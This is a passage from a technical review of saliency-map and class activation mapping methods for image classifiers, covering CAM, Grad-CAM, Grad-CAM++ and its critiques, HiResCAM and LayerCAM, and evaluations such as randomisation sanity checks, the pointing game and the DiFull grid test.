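Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two fixes to the randomisation test. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing it with the map from the randomised network. The second randomises the network from the bottom up, to avoid keeping the strong activations of early layers. The averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient and SmoothGrad maps considerably, but hardly affected guided backpropagation or the positive-weights rule. The largest gap between methods on VGG16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of the gap.

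Their other repair randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i.$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after randomisation. The program sorts the values of a map into $B$ bins, and $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. This method avoids SSIM and uses only two maps per picture. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, but a map of random values, which should always come last, still sometimes didn't.

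All ten methods changed to some degree, including the positive-weights rule, so Hedström and colleagues count them all as sensitive to the weights. This result doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because randomising the early layers changes the map that all the classes share, while randomising only the last layers mostly changes its scale.

In 2026 papers, whether a map counts as changed still depends on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a version of LRP that writes a network as the difference of two convex functions. When the last three layers of VGG16 were randomised, only one of three similarity measures, SSIM, showed a change. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map that only flips sign counts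 as unchanged.

Cosine similarity is especially misleading for smooth maps with no negative values, such as those from RISE. In the earlier three-input example, RISE's scores were $(1, 1, 0.75)$. If randomisation changed them to $(0.75, 1, 1)$, the lowest-scoring input would tie for first place, but the cosine between the two maps would still be 0.98. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports this pattern on a vision transformer, where RISE maps kept a cosine of nearly 1 after randomisation although the ranking of the patches deteriorated. The network's built-in map had a cosine of 0.963, but its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 10.9 per cent, about what would be expected by chance.

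### What a pass or a failure proves

Passing the randomisation test shows that the weights affect the map. Sarpong and Commey point out that this is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. The map may still give high scores to pixels that made no difference to the answer. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) calls dependence on the weights "sensitivity" and reserves "faithfulness" for tests that delete parts of the input.

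A high similarity score alone does not prove that a method doesn't depend on the weights, because the network may have kept much of its behaviour or the picture may contain only one object. The evidence is much stronger if randomising the weights clearly changed the class scores, or if an intact network gives the same map for different classes. A map that stays the same in these tests can't explain why the network predicted one class rather than another, or help find a fault in the last layers.

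A map that is the same for every class may still be useful where the classes don't compete for different parts of the picture. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease, where the whole brain is affected and small local features are enough to predict the disease. In a photograph of a cat and a spaniel, however, such a map would not show which animal led to the answer.

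## Grad-CAM++ and the Grad-CAM method it modifies

Grad-CAM++ explains a class score by taking its gradients with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, rather than the pixels, and using them to weight the activations in those maps. Like a gradient map, it needs one backward pass, and like excitation backpropagation, it accounts for how active each unit is. It modifies Grad-CAM, which generalises the earlier class activation mapping (CAM).

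### Splitting a class score by position

Zhou and colleagues introduced CAM in 2016 for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps $A^1, A^2$ and so on, each with $Z$ positions. The network averages each map over all its positions, a step known as global average pooling, and a single linear layer combines the averages into class scores. Leaving out a constant, the score is

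$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k.$$

The first form follows the network's own order of calculation. The second gives the same number, but its inner sum shows what each position contributed. That inner sum is the CAM map:

$$L_{ij}^c=\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k.$$

This split is exact. Setting all the activations at position $(i,j)$ to zero would lower the score by $L_{ij}^c/Z$, so CAM is an occlusion map for feature-map cells. Hiding the pixels under a cell is a different operation, because receptive fields overlap, so one pixel affects many cells. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from cells to pixels "a huge leap of trust", although convolutional networks preserve a lot of location information.

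CAM can't be applied directly to VGG-16, because several fully connected layers follow its convolutions. Those layers have to be replaced and the network retrained. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that this raised the classification error on ImageNet from 30.38 to 33.40 per cent. The map also explains the retrained network rather than the original.

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided the retraining by replacing the class weights with average gradients:

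$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

The final ReLU removes positions with a negative total, which are likely to belong to other classes. Any differentiable output can replace $S_c$, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question. For a network with the CAM ending, the derivative is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from scale and the ReLU. For other networks, the weights are a linear approximation of everything after the chosen layer, so saturation can still distort the map.

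For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation.

### Several objects of one class

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) criticized Grad-CAM for often missing some objects when a picture contains several of the same class. It also tends to mark only part of a single object, such as a section of a snake.

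The Grad-CAM++ paper illustrates the problem with three feature maps of 80 positions each. The detected object covers 15 positions in the first map, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. The activation and the derivative are both 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the derivatives gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object comes out 7.5 times fainter than the largest. Dividing each derivative by the sum of the derivatives in its map instead gives every map a weight of 1, so the objects are equally bright.

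Grad-CAM++ generalises this idea. It gives each position its own coefficient and counts only positive derivatives:

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right).$$

Here $Y_c$ is a smooth function of the class score. To find the alphas, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that $Y_c$ equals the sum of the feature maps' totals, each multiplied by its weight, much as in CAM. They insert the formula for the weights, drop the ReLU and differentiate twice. The class score itself won't do for $Y_c$, because a network of ReLUs is linear in pieces and its second derivatives are zero. They therefore use $Y_c=\exp(S_c)$, which leads to

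$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{g^2}{2g^2+g^3\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k}=\frac{1}{2+g\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k},\qquad g=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

Grad-CAM++ sets the alpha to zero where $g$ is zero. One ordinary backward pass computes every $g$, so the method takes little more computation than Grad-CAM.

This formula doesn't give equal weights in the example. For an object that covers $n$ positions, every alpha is $1/(2+n)$, so the weight is $n/(2+n)$.

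| Positions covered | Grad-CAM weight | Intended weight | Weight from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.188 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.50 |

The largest object is still 1.8 times as bright as the smallest, though that is much closer than under Grad-CAM.

### Showing the network only the marked parts

To test the maps, Chattopadhyay and colleagues enlarged each one, multiplied the picture by it and ran the network on the result. Bright areas of the map stay visible and the rest goes dark. Let $P_n$ be the class probability for the complete picture $n$, and $O_n$ the probability for the masked one. The average drop is

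$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{\max(0,\,P_n-O_n)}{P_n}.$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50 per cent drop, and a rise counts as zero. The increase in confidence is the percentage of pictures for which the probability rises. The win rate is the percentage for which one method's map causes a smaller fall than the other's.

| Network and pictures | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Increase in confidence, Grad-CAM++ | Increase in confidence, Grad-CAM |
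|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 36.84 | 46.56 | 17.05 | 13.42 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 19.53 | 28.54 | 18.96 | 21.43 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 62.75 | 82.86 | 8.24 | 3.16 |
| AlexNet, VOC 2007 | 29.16 | 45.82 | 19.76 | 14.38 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.90 | 30.36 | 22.16 | 22.11 |
| ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 16.19 | 20.86 | 19.52 | 21.99 |

Grad-CAM++ had the lower average drop in every case, and its win rate with VGG-16 on ImageNet was 70.72 per cent. The results on VOC 2007 are mixed, because Grad-CAM raised the network's confidence more often than Grad-CAM++ did with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The gap in average drop was small for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which makes sense because the problem in the example doesn't arise in a ResNet. The derivative in a ResNet is the same at every position, so Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map doesn't depend on how much of the map the object covers.

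A weakness of average drop is that a map usually scores better if it leaves more of the picture visible. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) demonstrates this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a single zero in the top left corner. It explains nothing, but its average drop and increase in confidence are almost ideal. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had anticipated this problem and also compared the two methods by keeping the same fraction of pixels from each map. Grad-CAM++ preserved at least as much confidence at every fraction. This comparison is better evidence than the table because neither method could gain by marking a larger area.

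They also measured how well the maps overlapped with the boxes around objects in VOC 2012. They counted the pixels inside the box whose values exceeded a threshold, and divided by the area of the box plus the number of such pixels outside it. At thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, and Grad-CAM scored 0.33, 0.28 and 0.16. A shared threshold favours the method with the broader bright areas. If each method uses its best threshold of the three, Grad-CAM++ leads by 0.38 to 0.33.

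In a further test, 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning compared maps from the two methods for 250 pictures from five classes. They chose the map that best described the object, or answered that the two were the same. Each picture was worth one point, divided according to the answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08, and "same" 84.23. Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret the preference for Grad-CAM++ as greater trust in the network. But the question was about the object, so the answers measure how well people thought the maps located it and provide little evidence about faithfulness.

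Another test trained a smaller network to match both the correct labels and a larger network's maps. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network's error was 6.74 per cent with Grad-CAM++ maps, 6.86 with Grad-CAM maps and 6.78 without any maps. Training with Grad-CAM++ maps therefore led to four fewer errors on the 10,000 test pictures than training without maps.

### Most of the gain comes from positive gradients

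Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried keeping the alphas but including negative derivatives. With VGG-16 on VOC 2007, the average drop rose to 32.43 per cent, worse than Grad-CAM's 28.54. The alphas therefore did not help without the restriction to positive derivatives, which raises the question of whether they help when that restriction is kept.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, argue that the alpha weights in Grad-CAM++ make little difference and that their derivation is wrong. The derivation starts from one equation per class, but every unit in the layer has its own alpha. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has $512\times14\times14=100{,}352$ of these unknowns, so infinitely many sets of alphas satisfy the equation. The derivation gets a single answer by treating the alphas as constants, although they depend on the activations.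 Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x=x^2$ by differentiating both sides with $\alpha$ held fixed, which gives $\alpha=2x$ instead of the correct $\alpha=x$. The derivation also leaves out some of the cross-derivatives.

The choice of exponential is arbitrary too. $\exp(\lambda S_c)$ is just as smooth for any positive $\lambda$, and it changes the formula to

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{1}{2+\lambda g\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k}.$$

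In the example with three objects, the weights become $n/(2+\lambda n)$. They are nearly equal when $\lambda$ is very large, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues intended, but return to the ratio of 15 to 4 to 2 when it is very small. The derivation gives no reason to choose $\lambda=1$ over other values.

When Lerma and Lucas ran VGG-16 on a sample picture, the second term in the denominator was usually tiny compared with 2, and the alphas lay between about 0.48 and 0.53. They found the same pattern across 10,000 pictures. This is expected in a network with the CAM ending, where the second term is the feature map's contribution to the class score. ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps in its last layer, so most of these contributions are very small. With nearly constant alphas, Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives removed, and it does little of the equalising it was designed to do.

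Lerma and Lucas also criticise the formula as numerically unstable. The denominator can come close to zero, and over the 10,000 pictures the alphas ranged from about −1.4 million to 559,000. This does no harm in the standard method, because no activation is negative after a ReLU. The denominator can then fall below 2 only where the derivative is negative, and Grad-CAM++ multiplies those alphas by zero. The instability could matter in layers with negative activations, and it may partly explain why the version that kept negative derivatives did so badly.

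To compare the methods, they ran VGG-16 on each picture multiplied by each map and calculated the ratio of the resulting probabilities. They then took the geometric mean of the ratios over 4,219 pictures that the network had classified correctly with a probability above one half.

| Comparison | Maps from gradients of the class score | Maps from gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
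| Positive gradients over Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ over positive gradients | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Plain positive gradients account for most of the improvement. "Equivalent" is still slightly too strong for maps from the class score, because the remaining 6 per cent is too consistent over so many pictures to be chance. So Grad-CAM++ improves on Grad-CAM in this kind of test, but for a different reason than its inventors gave. Their claim about several objects of one class has weaker support. They show pictures of groups of dogs in which Grad-CAM++ marks every dog, but they don't score such pictures separately in any of their tests. Lerma and Lucas think that a separate coefficient for each position could still be useful if its formula were stable and properly justified.

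Ignoring negative derivatives can also make the map highlight objects of the wrong class. Suppose a picture shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right. One feature map responds to fur, with an activation of 2 on each animal and a weight of 1 for "dog". Another responds only to cats, with an activation of 2 on the right and a weight of −1. Grad-CAM's map for "dog" gives the dog 2 and the cat $2-2=0$. With positive gradients only, both animals get 2. Excitation backpropagation without the contrast has the same problem, because it ignores negative weights.

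Later comparisons don't consistently favour Grad-CAM++. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) found the two almost tied on average drop, where lower is better, with 18.44 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 17.94 for Grad-CAM. On leaf diseases, *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports 61.6 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 41.5 for Grad-CAM. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) found a wider gap on hand signs, with 97.40 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 53.71 for Grad-CAM. Its Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, so masking the picture with them removed parts of the hand that the network needed. Grad-CAM also did better on deletion and insertion, which use only the order of the pixels, so the size of the map doesn't fully explain the gap. Software may add to the disagreement between papers, since Lerma and Lucas found that some programs labelled "Grad-CAM" already drop the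 negative derivatives.

### Highlighting places the network ignores

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both give each feature map a single weight, which can put the bright spot in the wrong place if the later layers treat positions differently. For example, if a feature map has three positions and the score is $S=4A_1-A_3$, the network ignores the middle position, but both methods give it the same weight as the other two. LayerCAM and HiResCAM, the last two methods in the table, use a separate derivative at each position.

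| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Derivative | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Drop in score if set to zero | 8 | 0 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| LayerCAM | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM, before the final ReLU | 8 | 0 | −4 |

The average derivative is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is a copy of the feature map. It is brightest at the position that lowers the score, and it also highlights a position that has no effect on the score. Grad-CAM++ produces the same pattern at a different scale.

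Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether CAM methods highlight parts of an image that a network cannot use. They trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image, and most CAM methods still gave positive scores to that part. The test is unusually clear-cut because the network's design determines which parts of the image it can use.

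HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the feature maps:

$$L_{ij}^c=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k.$$

HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to a late layer instead of the pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution, the map's values add up to the class score apart from a constant, and each value equals the drop in the score when that position is set to zero. This isn't guaranteed for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, and it applies only to cells of the feature map, not pixels. For ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at the last convolutional layer.

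Draelos and Carin therefore removed the average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM. Crowd workers looked at 250 pairs of maps from the altered ResNet and, for most classes, judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, at 31.8 per cent on the ResNet compared with 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM. But HiResCAM shows exactly which cells contributed to the score in these networks, so the Grad-CAM maps were less faithful even though people found them more focused. On chest scans classified by another network, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall as evidence for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

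### Forty-nine values for 50,176 pixels

The last feature maps of a ResNet are 7 by 7 for a picture 224 pixels wide, so each value covers a square 32 pixels wide. In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out that the feature map is 1,024 times smaller than the picture, and that interpolation supplies 99.9 per cent of the values in the finished heat map.

Bilinear interpolation only blends neighbouring values, so it adds no information. The smooth outline that seems to follow an animal's back comes from this blending. The map can only peak at one of the original 49 positions, or on a plateau between equal ones. If two small objects lie within the same cell, the map can't separate them. VGG-16's last convolutional layer is finer, at 14 by 14, but its cells are still 16 pixels wide.

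Selvaraju and colleagues sharpened Grad-CAM maps by multiplying them by a guided backpropagation map, and Grad-CAM++ maps can be sharpened the same way. The product shows details such as individual stripes and whiskers. But the guided backpropagation map hardly changes with the choice of class, so only the coarse Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ map makes the product specific to a class.

### Getting a finer map

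An earlier layer has a larger grid, but its features are simpler and many classes share them. One weight per feature map is then a poor summary, because the same edge detector responds to both the object and the background. LayerCAM uses the positive derivative at each position instead:

$$L_{ij}^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\Big)A_{ij}^k\Big).$$

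It still needs only one backward pass. In early layers, however, it picks up the same kind of noise that affects gradient maps.

*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) presents FG-CAM, which starts at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM works best. FG-CAM multiplies each feature map by its Grad-CAM weight. Before adding up the channels, it sends the values back through the network to the layer with the desired resolution, using the z-plus rule from excitation backpropagation. It can continue to the pixels, with a different rule for the last step because pixel values can be negative.

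Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a version of VGG-16. For each map, they kept the highest-ranked half of the pixels and blurred the rest, so a method couldn't improve its average drop by marking a larger area.

| Grid | Cell width in pixels | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 16 | 44.53 | 24.25 | 18.69 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 | 72.89 | 27.32 | 19.55 |
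| 56 × 56 | 4 | 83.80 | 30.76 | 19.65 |

Grad-CAM becomes useless in the earlier layers, LayerCAM gets moderately worse and FG-CAM hardly changes. At the pixel level, FG-CAM's average drop was 16.81 per cent, compared with 25.48 for LRP. FG-CAM needs an implementation of the z-plus rule for every type of layer, which is harder to set up than an ordinary backward pass. Sixt and colleagues showed that the signals for different classes converge under this rule, so FG-CAM's fine detail may also depend little on the class. Average drop can't detect this, because it is calculated for one class at a time.

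CAMERAS still uses the last layer but enlarges the picture instead. Jalwana and colleagues ran the network on up to seven copies of increasing size, the largest about 1,000 pixels wide, and skipped any copy that changed the network's answer. They enlarged the activations and derivatives from each copy to the original picture's size, averaged them separately, and multiplied the two averages position by position. A ResNet turns a picture 1,000 pixels wide into a grid of about 31 by 31, so each cell is about 7 pixels wide in the original picture. This finer grid adds information, which interpolation does not. But the largest copy has about 20 times as many pixels as the original, and the map describes how the network responds to a range of picture sizes, not just the one it normally uses.

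On the pointing game with VOC 2007, CAMERAS reached 94.2 per cent accuracy with ResNet-50, compared with 90.4 for Grad-CAM, but with VGG-16 it scored 86.2, slightly below Grad-CAM's 86.6. CAMERAS also marked the spoon in a picture of chocolate sauce without any tuning for that picture. Fong and Vedaldi's search for a mask had marked the spoon too.

### Current CAM methods

In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods. They recommend gradient-based versions as a fast first check, and warn that a sharper map may only show the wrong evidence in more detail.

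Score-CAM, one of the alternatives in the review, uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map, masks the picture with it and uses the resulting class probability as that map's weight, so it combines CAM with occlusion. In the *Cluster-CAM* comparison, Score-CAM lowered the average drop to 12.21 per cent but took about 60 times as long as Grad-CAM. *Cluster-CAM* groups similar feature maps, which reduced the time to about five times Grad-CAM's, with an average drop of 11.60 per cent.

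Finer-CAM explains the difference $S_c-S_d$ between the scores of the class and a similar one, such as two species of bird, without changing the map's resolution. For a network with the CAM ending, this replaces the weights $w_k^c$ with $w_k^c-w_k^d$, so features that support both classes equally disappear from the map. As with contrastive excitation backpropagation, the result depends on the comparison, and the user has to choose a suitable second class.

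*On Thin Ice* (2025) uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM for aerial photographs, where an animal may be smaller than one cell of the last layer, because neither method averages the gradients over the whole map. *Combi-CAM* (2026) combines maps from several layers to explain how a network guesses where a photograph was taken. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) merges Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, and still uses Grad-CAM++ as a baseline and average drop as a test.

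## Comparing where the maps point

Grad-CAM, excitation backpropagation and the masking methods all did well in their inventors' tests, but those tests used different software, networks and pictures. In 2019, Fong and colleagues removed some of these differences by rerunning the pointing game with TorchRay, a software library they released with their own versions of popular methods. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the named object.

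### Nine entries in one code base

The rerun covered eight methods and a baseline that always points at the centre of the picture. It used the networks from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, converted to the new library. Each entry in the table gives the percentage accuracy on all the pictures, then on the difficult subset.

| Method | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO14, ResNet50 | VOC07, VGG16 | COCO14, VGG16 |
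|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| Gradient | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 |
| MWP | 84.4 / 70.8 | 49.6 / 43.9 | 77.1 / 56.6 | 39.8 / 32.8 |
| c-MWP | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 |
| RISE | 86.4 / 78.8 | 54.7 / 50.0 | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 |
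| Extremal perturbations | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 |

On ResNet50, c-MWP scores highest on both full sets of pictures. Its lead over Grad-CAM on VOC07 is only 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much. With about 5,000 pictures, a score near 90 per cent can shift by roughly 0.4 points by chance, depending on which pictures are in the test. Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on the difficult subset.

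The methods rank differently on VGG16. Extremal perturbations score highest on VOC07, where c-MWP is seven points below RISE, and Grad-CAM scores highest on COCO. Switching networks changed c-MWP's VOC07 score by 10.8 points but changed the scores of RISE and extremal perturbations by less than one point, so a ranking from one network does not reliably predict the ranking on another.

The table also shows that a 2016 result on GoogleNet does not fully carry over to ResNet50. On GoogleNet, MWP was barely better than the gradient, and nearly all of c-MWP's advantage came from the contrast. On ResNet50, MWP is 12.1 points above the gradient on VOC07, and the contrast adds another 6.3.

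Always pointing at the centre scores 69.6 per cent on VOC07. The gradient map for ResNet50 scores only 2.7 points more. Deconvolution, which is not in the table, scores slightly less than centre pointing on both networks. But on the difficult subset, the ResNet50 gradient map scores 14.4 points more than centre pointing, so it does contain information about where objects are.

For extremal perturbations, Fong and colleagues combined masks covering 2.5 to 20 per cent of the picture on VOC07 and 1.8 to 10 per cent on COCO, where objects are smaller. Someone explaining a single picture wouldn't know the object's size in advance, so these scores are probably a little high.

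### What a single point leaves out

The pointing game uses only the highest point of each map, so c-MWP could have the best pointing score in 2016 even though its maps produced some of the worst bounding boxes.

The game also penalises faithful maps of networks that rely on the background. If, in a fifth of its boat pictures, a network recognised the boat by the water around it, a perfectly faithful map would score at most 80 per cent, while a program that only located boats could score 100 per cent.

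The usual 15-pixel margin around each object helps coarse maps. An object 20 pixels wide becomes a target 50 pixels wide, with more than six times the area. The centre of a 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell can be up to 16 pixels from the important feature in each direction, and the margin covers nearly all of that error.

Ties for the highest point help coarse maps even more. The software library Quantus counts a hit if any tied pixel lies on the object. *Playing the Network Backward* measured the effect on 565 ImageNet pictures with pixel-accurate outlines. One method it tested, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values by hiding superpixels. All the pixels in a superpixel get the same score, so typically about 1,000 pixels tied for the highest score. The table compares three ways of scoring the same maps.

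| Network and method | Any tied pixel counts | One tied pixel, chosen at random | Maps averaged over 16-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, KernelSHAP | 96.5% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 87.3% | 86.2% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-50, LRP with the gamma rule | 84.2% | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50, gradient | 55.6% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP | 96.1% | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| ViT-B/16, LRP with the gamma rule | 87.3% | 87.3% | 96.8% |
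| ViT-B/16, gradient | 36.1% | 36.1% | 38.2% |

KernelSHAP's lead depends entirely on the rule for ties. When all the maps have the same coarse blocks, LRP's score rises to match Grad-CAM's on ResNet-50. The gradient's score remains far lower, so fine resolution isn't the main reason it is low.

### Grids in which some cells cannot matter

When a heat map highlights an area outside the marked object, the map may be wrong, or the network may have used the background. Comparing the map with the marked object can't show which is true. Rao, Böhle and Schiele therefore built networks in which certain parts of the input cannot affect the output (*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, 2022). They used the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet18. An extended version of the paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added five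 more networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152.

Their starting point was an existing test called the grid pointing game, or GridPG. It arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid and asks for a map of one of the classes. The score for cell $i$ is its share of all the positive values in the map:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in \text{cell } j} A^+(p)},$$

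where $A^+(p)$ is the positive value at pixel $p$. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. Unlike the original pointing game, this takes the whole map into account. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

That precaution isn't always enough. In one grid, two cells contained different kinds of dog, and the occlusion map for one dog marked both cells. The network processes the whole grid at once, so the second dog may really have raised the score for the first.

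DiFull, their stricter test, removes this doubt by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own final classifying layers. The score from the top left cell then depends only on the top left photograph, so any weight in another cell must be an error. Blanking out the other cells would not guarantee this, because a network can respond to the shape and position of a blank patch. The bottom right cell contains a photograph of the same class as the top left one, to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

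Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM failed in this way. They give each feature map a single weight for all positions, so they marked both photographs of the class even though only one could affect the score. LayerCAM weights each position separately and avoided the problem.

Maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input stayed almost entirely inside the correct cell. These methods pass the test automatically because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion maps also stayed almost entirely inside the correct cell, since covering a disconnected cell can't change the score.

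RISE did badly, with maps that concentrated on the right cell in roughly half the cases and were noisy in the rest. Rao and colleagues blame the random masks, which can give pixels in other cells credit by chance. They used only 1,000 masks, so more masks should help. But if they applied the scoring formula to the usual RISE scores, RISE's high baseline also lowered its result. If pixels in the right cell score 20 per cent above that baseline, their share is $1.2/(1.2+3)=0.29$ even with unlimited masks, hardly better than the 0.25 for a uniform map.

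LRP passed with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-weights rule of excitation backpropagation in most of the convolutions. However, Rao and colleagues show that one can rewrite the network so that the positive-weights rule fails, without changing any output. A small example works like this. Let

$$S = h_1 + h_2 - h_3,$$

where $h_1=1$ comes from the right cell, and $h_2$ and $h_3$ both add up the same activations from the other cells, giving 9 each. The last two terms always cancel, so the other cells have no effect on $S$. Yet a walk that follows only positive weights goes to $h_2$ nine times out of ten. In this example the contrastive version repairs the damage. The walk for "not this class" always goes to $h_3$, so the difference is 0.1 for the right cell and −0.1 for the others, which the final step sets to zero.

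DiFull doesn't test whether a map is right within a cell. A map could mark the grass instead of the dog and still get a perfect score, so Rao and colleagues treat passing the test as a minimum requirement. Its networks are also artificial, so they built a milder version, DiPart, in which the photographs pass through the convolutions together but have separate classifying layers. Features near a border can then include information from the neighbouring cell. The results were very similar to DiFull's.

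### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, whereas a pixel-level map has to explain the whole network. To compare the methods on equal terms, Rao and colleagues applied each one at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. They treated everything before the chosen layer as a fixed preprocessing step.

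On GridPG, gradient maps, integrated gradients and gradient times input spread their positive values almost evenly over the four cells when computed at the input pixels. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Both also kept their near-perfect results on DiFull, so they are a better choice than Grad-CAM when a coarse map is enough. The plain gradient improved little at the last layer because average pooling makes the derivative the same at every position in most of these networks.

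The CAM methods got worse when moved in the opposite direction, to the input. There, all of them except LayerCAM highlighted edges in all four cells, and their median score on VGG19 was below that of a uniform map. So a large part of Grad-CAM's advantage in ordinary comparisons comes from the layer where people use it. Layer choice probably also has some effect on the TorchRay results, since Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation stop at internal layers while RISE and extremal perturbations mask pixels.

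LRP localised well at every depth, but only if its rule strongly favoured positive weights. With the gamma rule, maps at the input were poor for $\gamma$ up to 0.01 and good for larger values. Rao and colleagues suggest that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs from the last layer all the way down. The input map then depends mostly on what the last layer already showed. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that the same rule loses class information on the way down, and it means the good localisation score reflects only part of the network's calculation.

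### Blurring a gradient map

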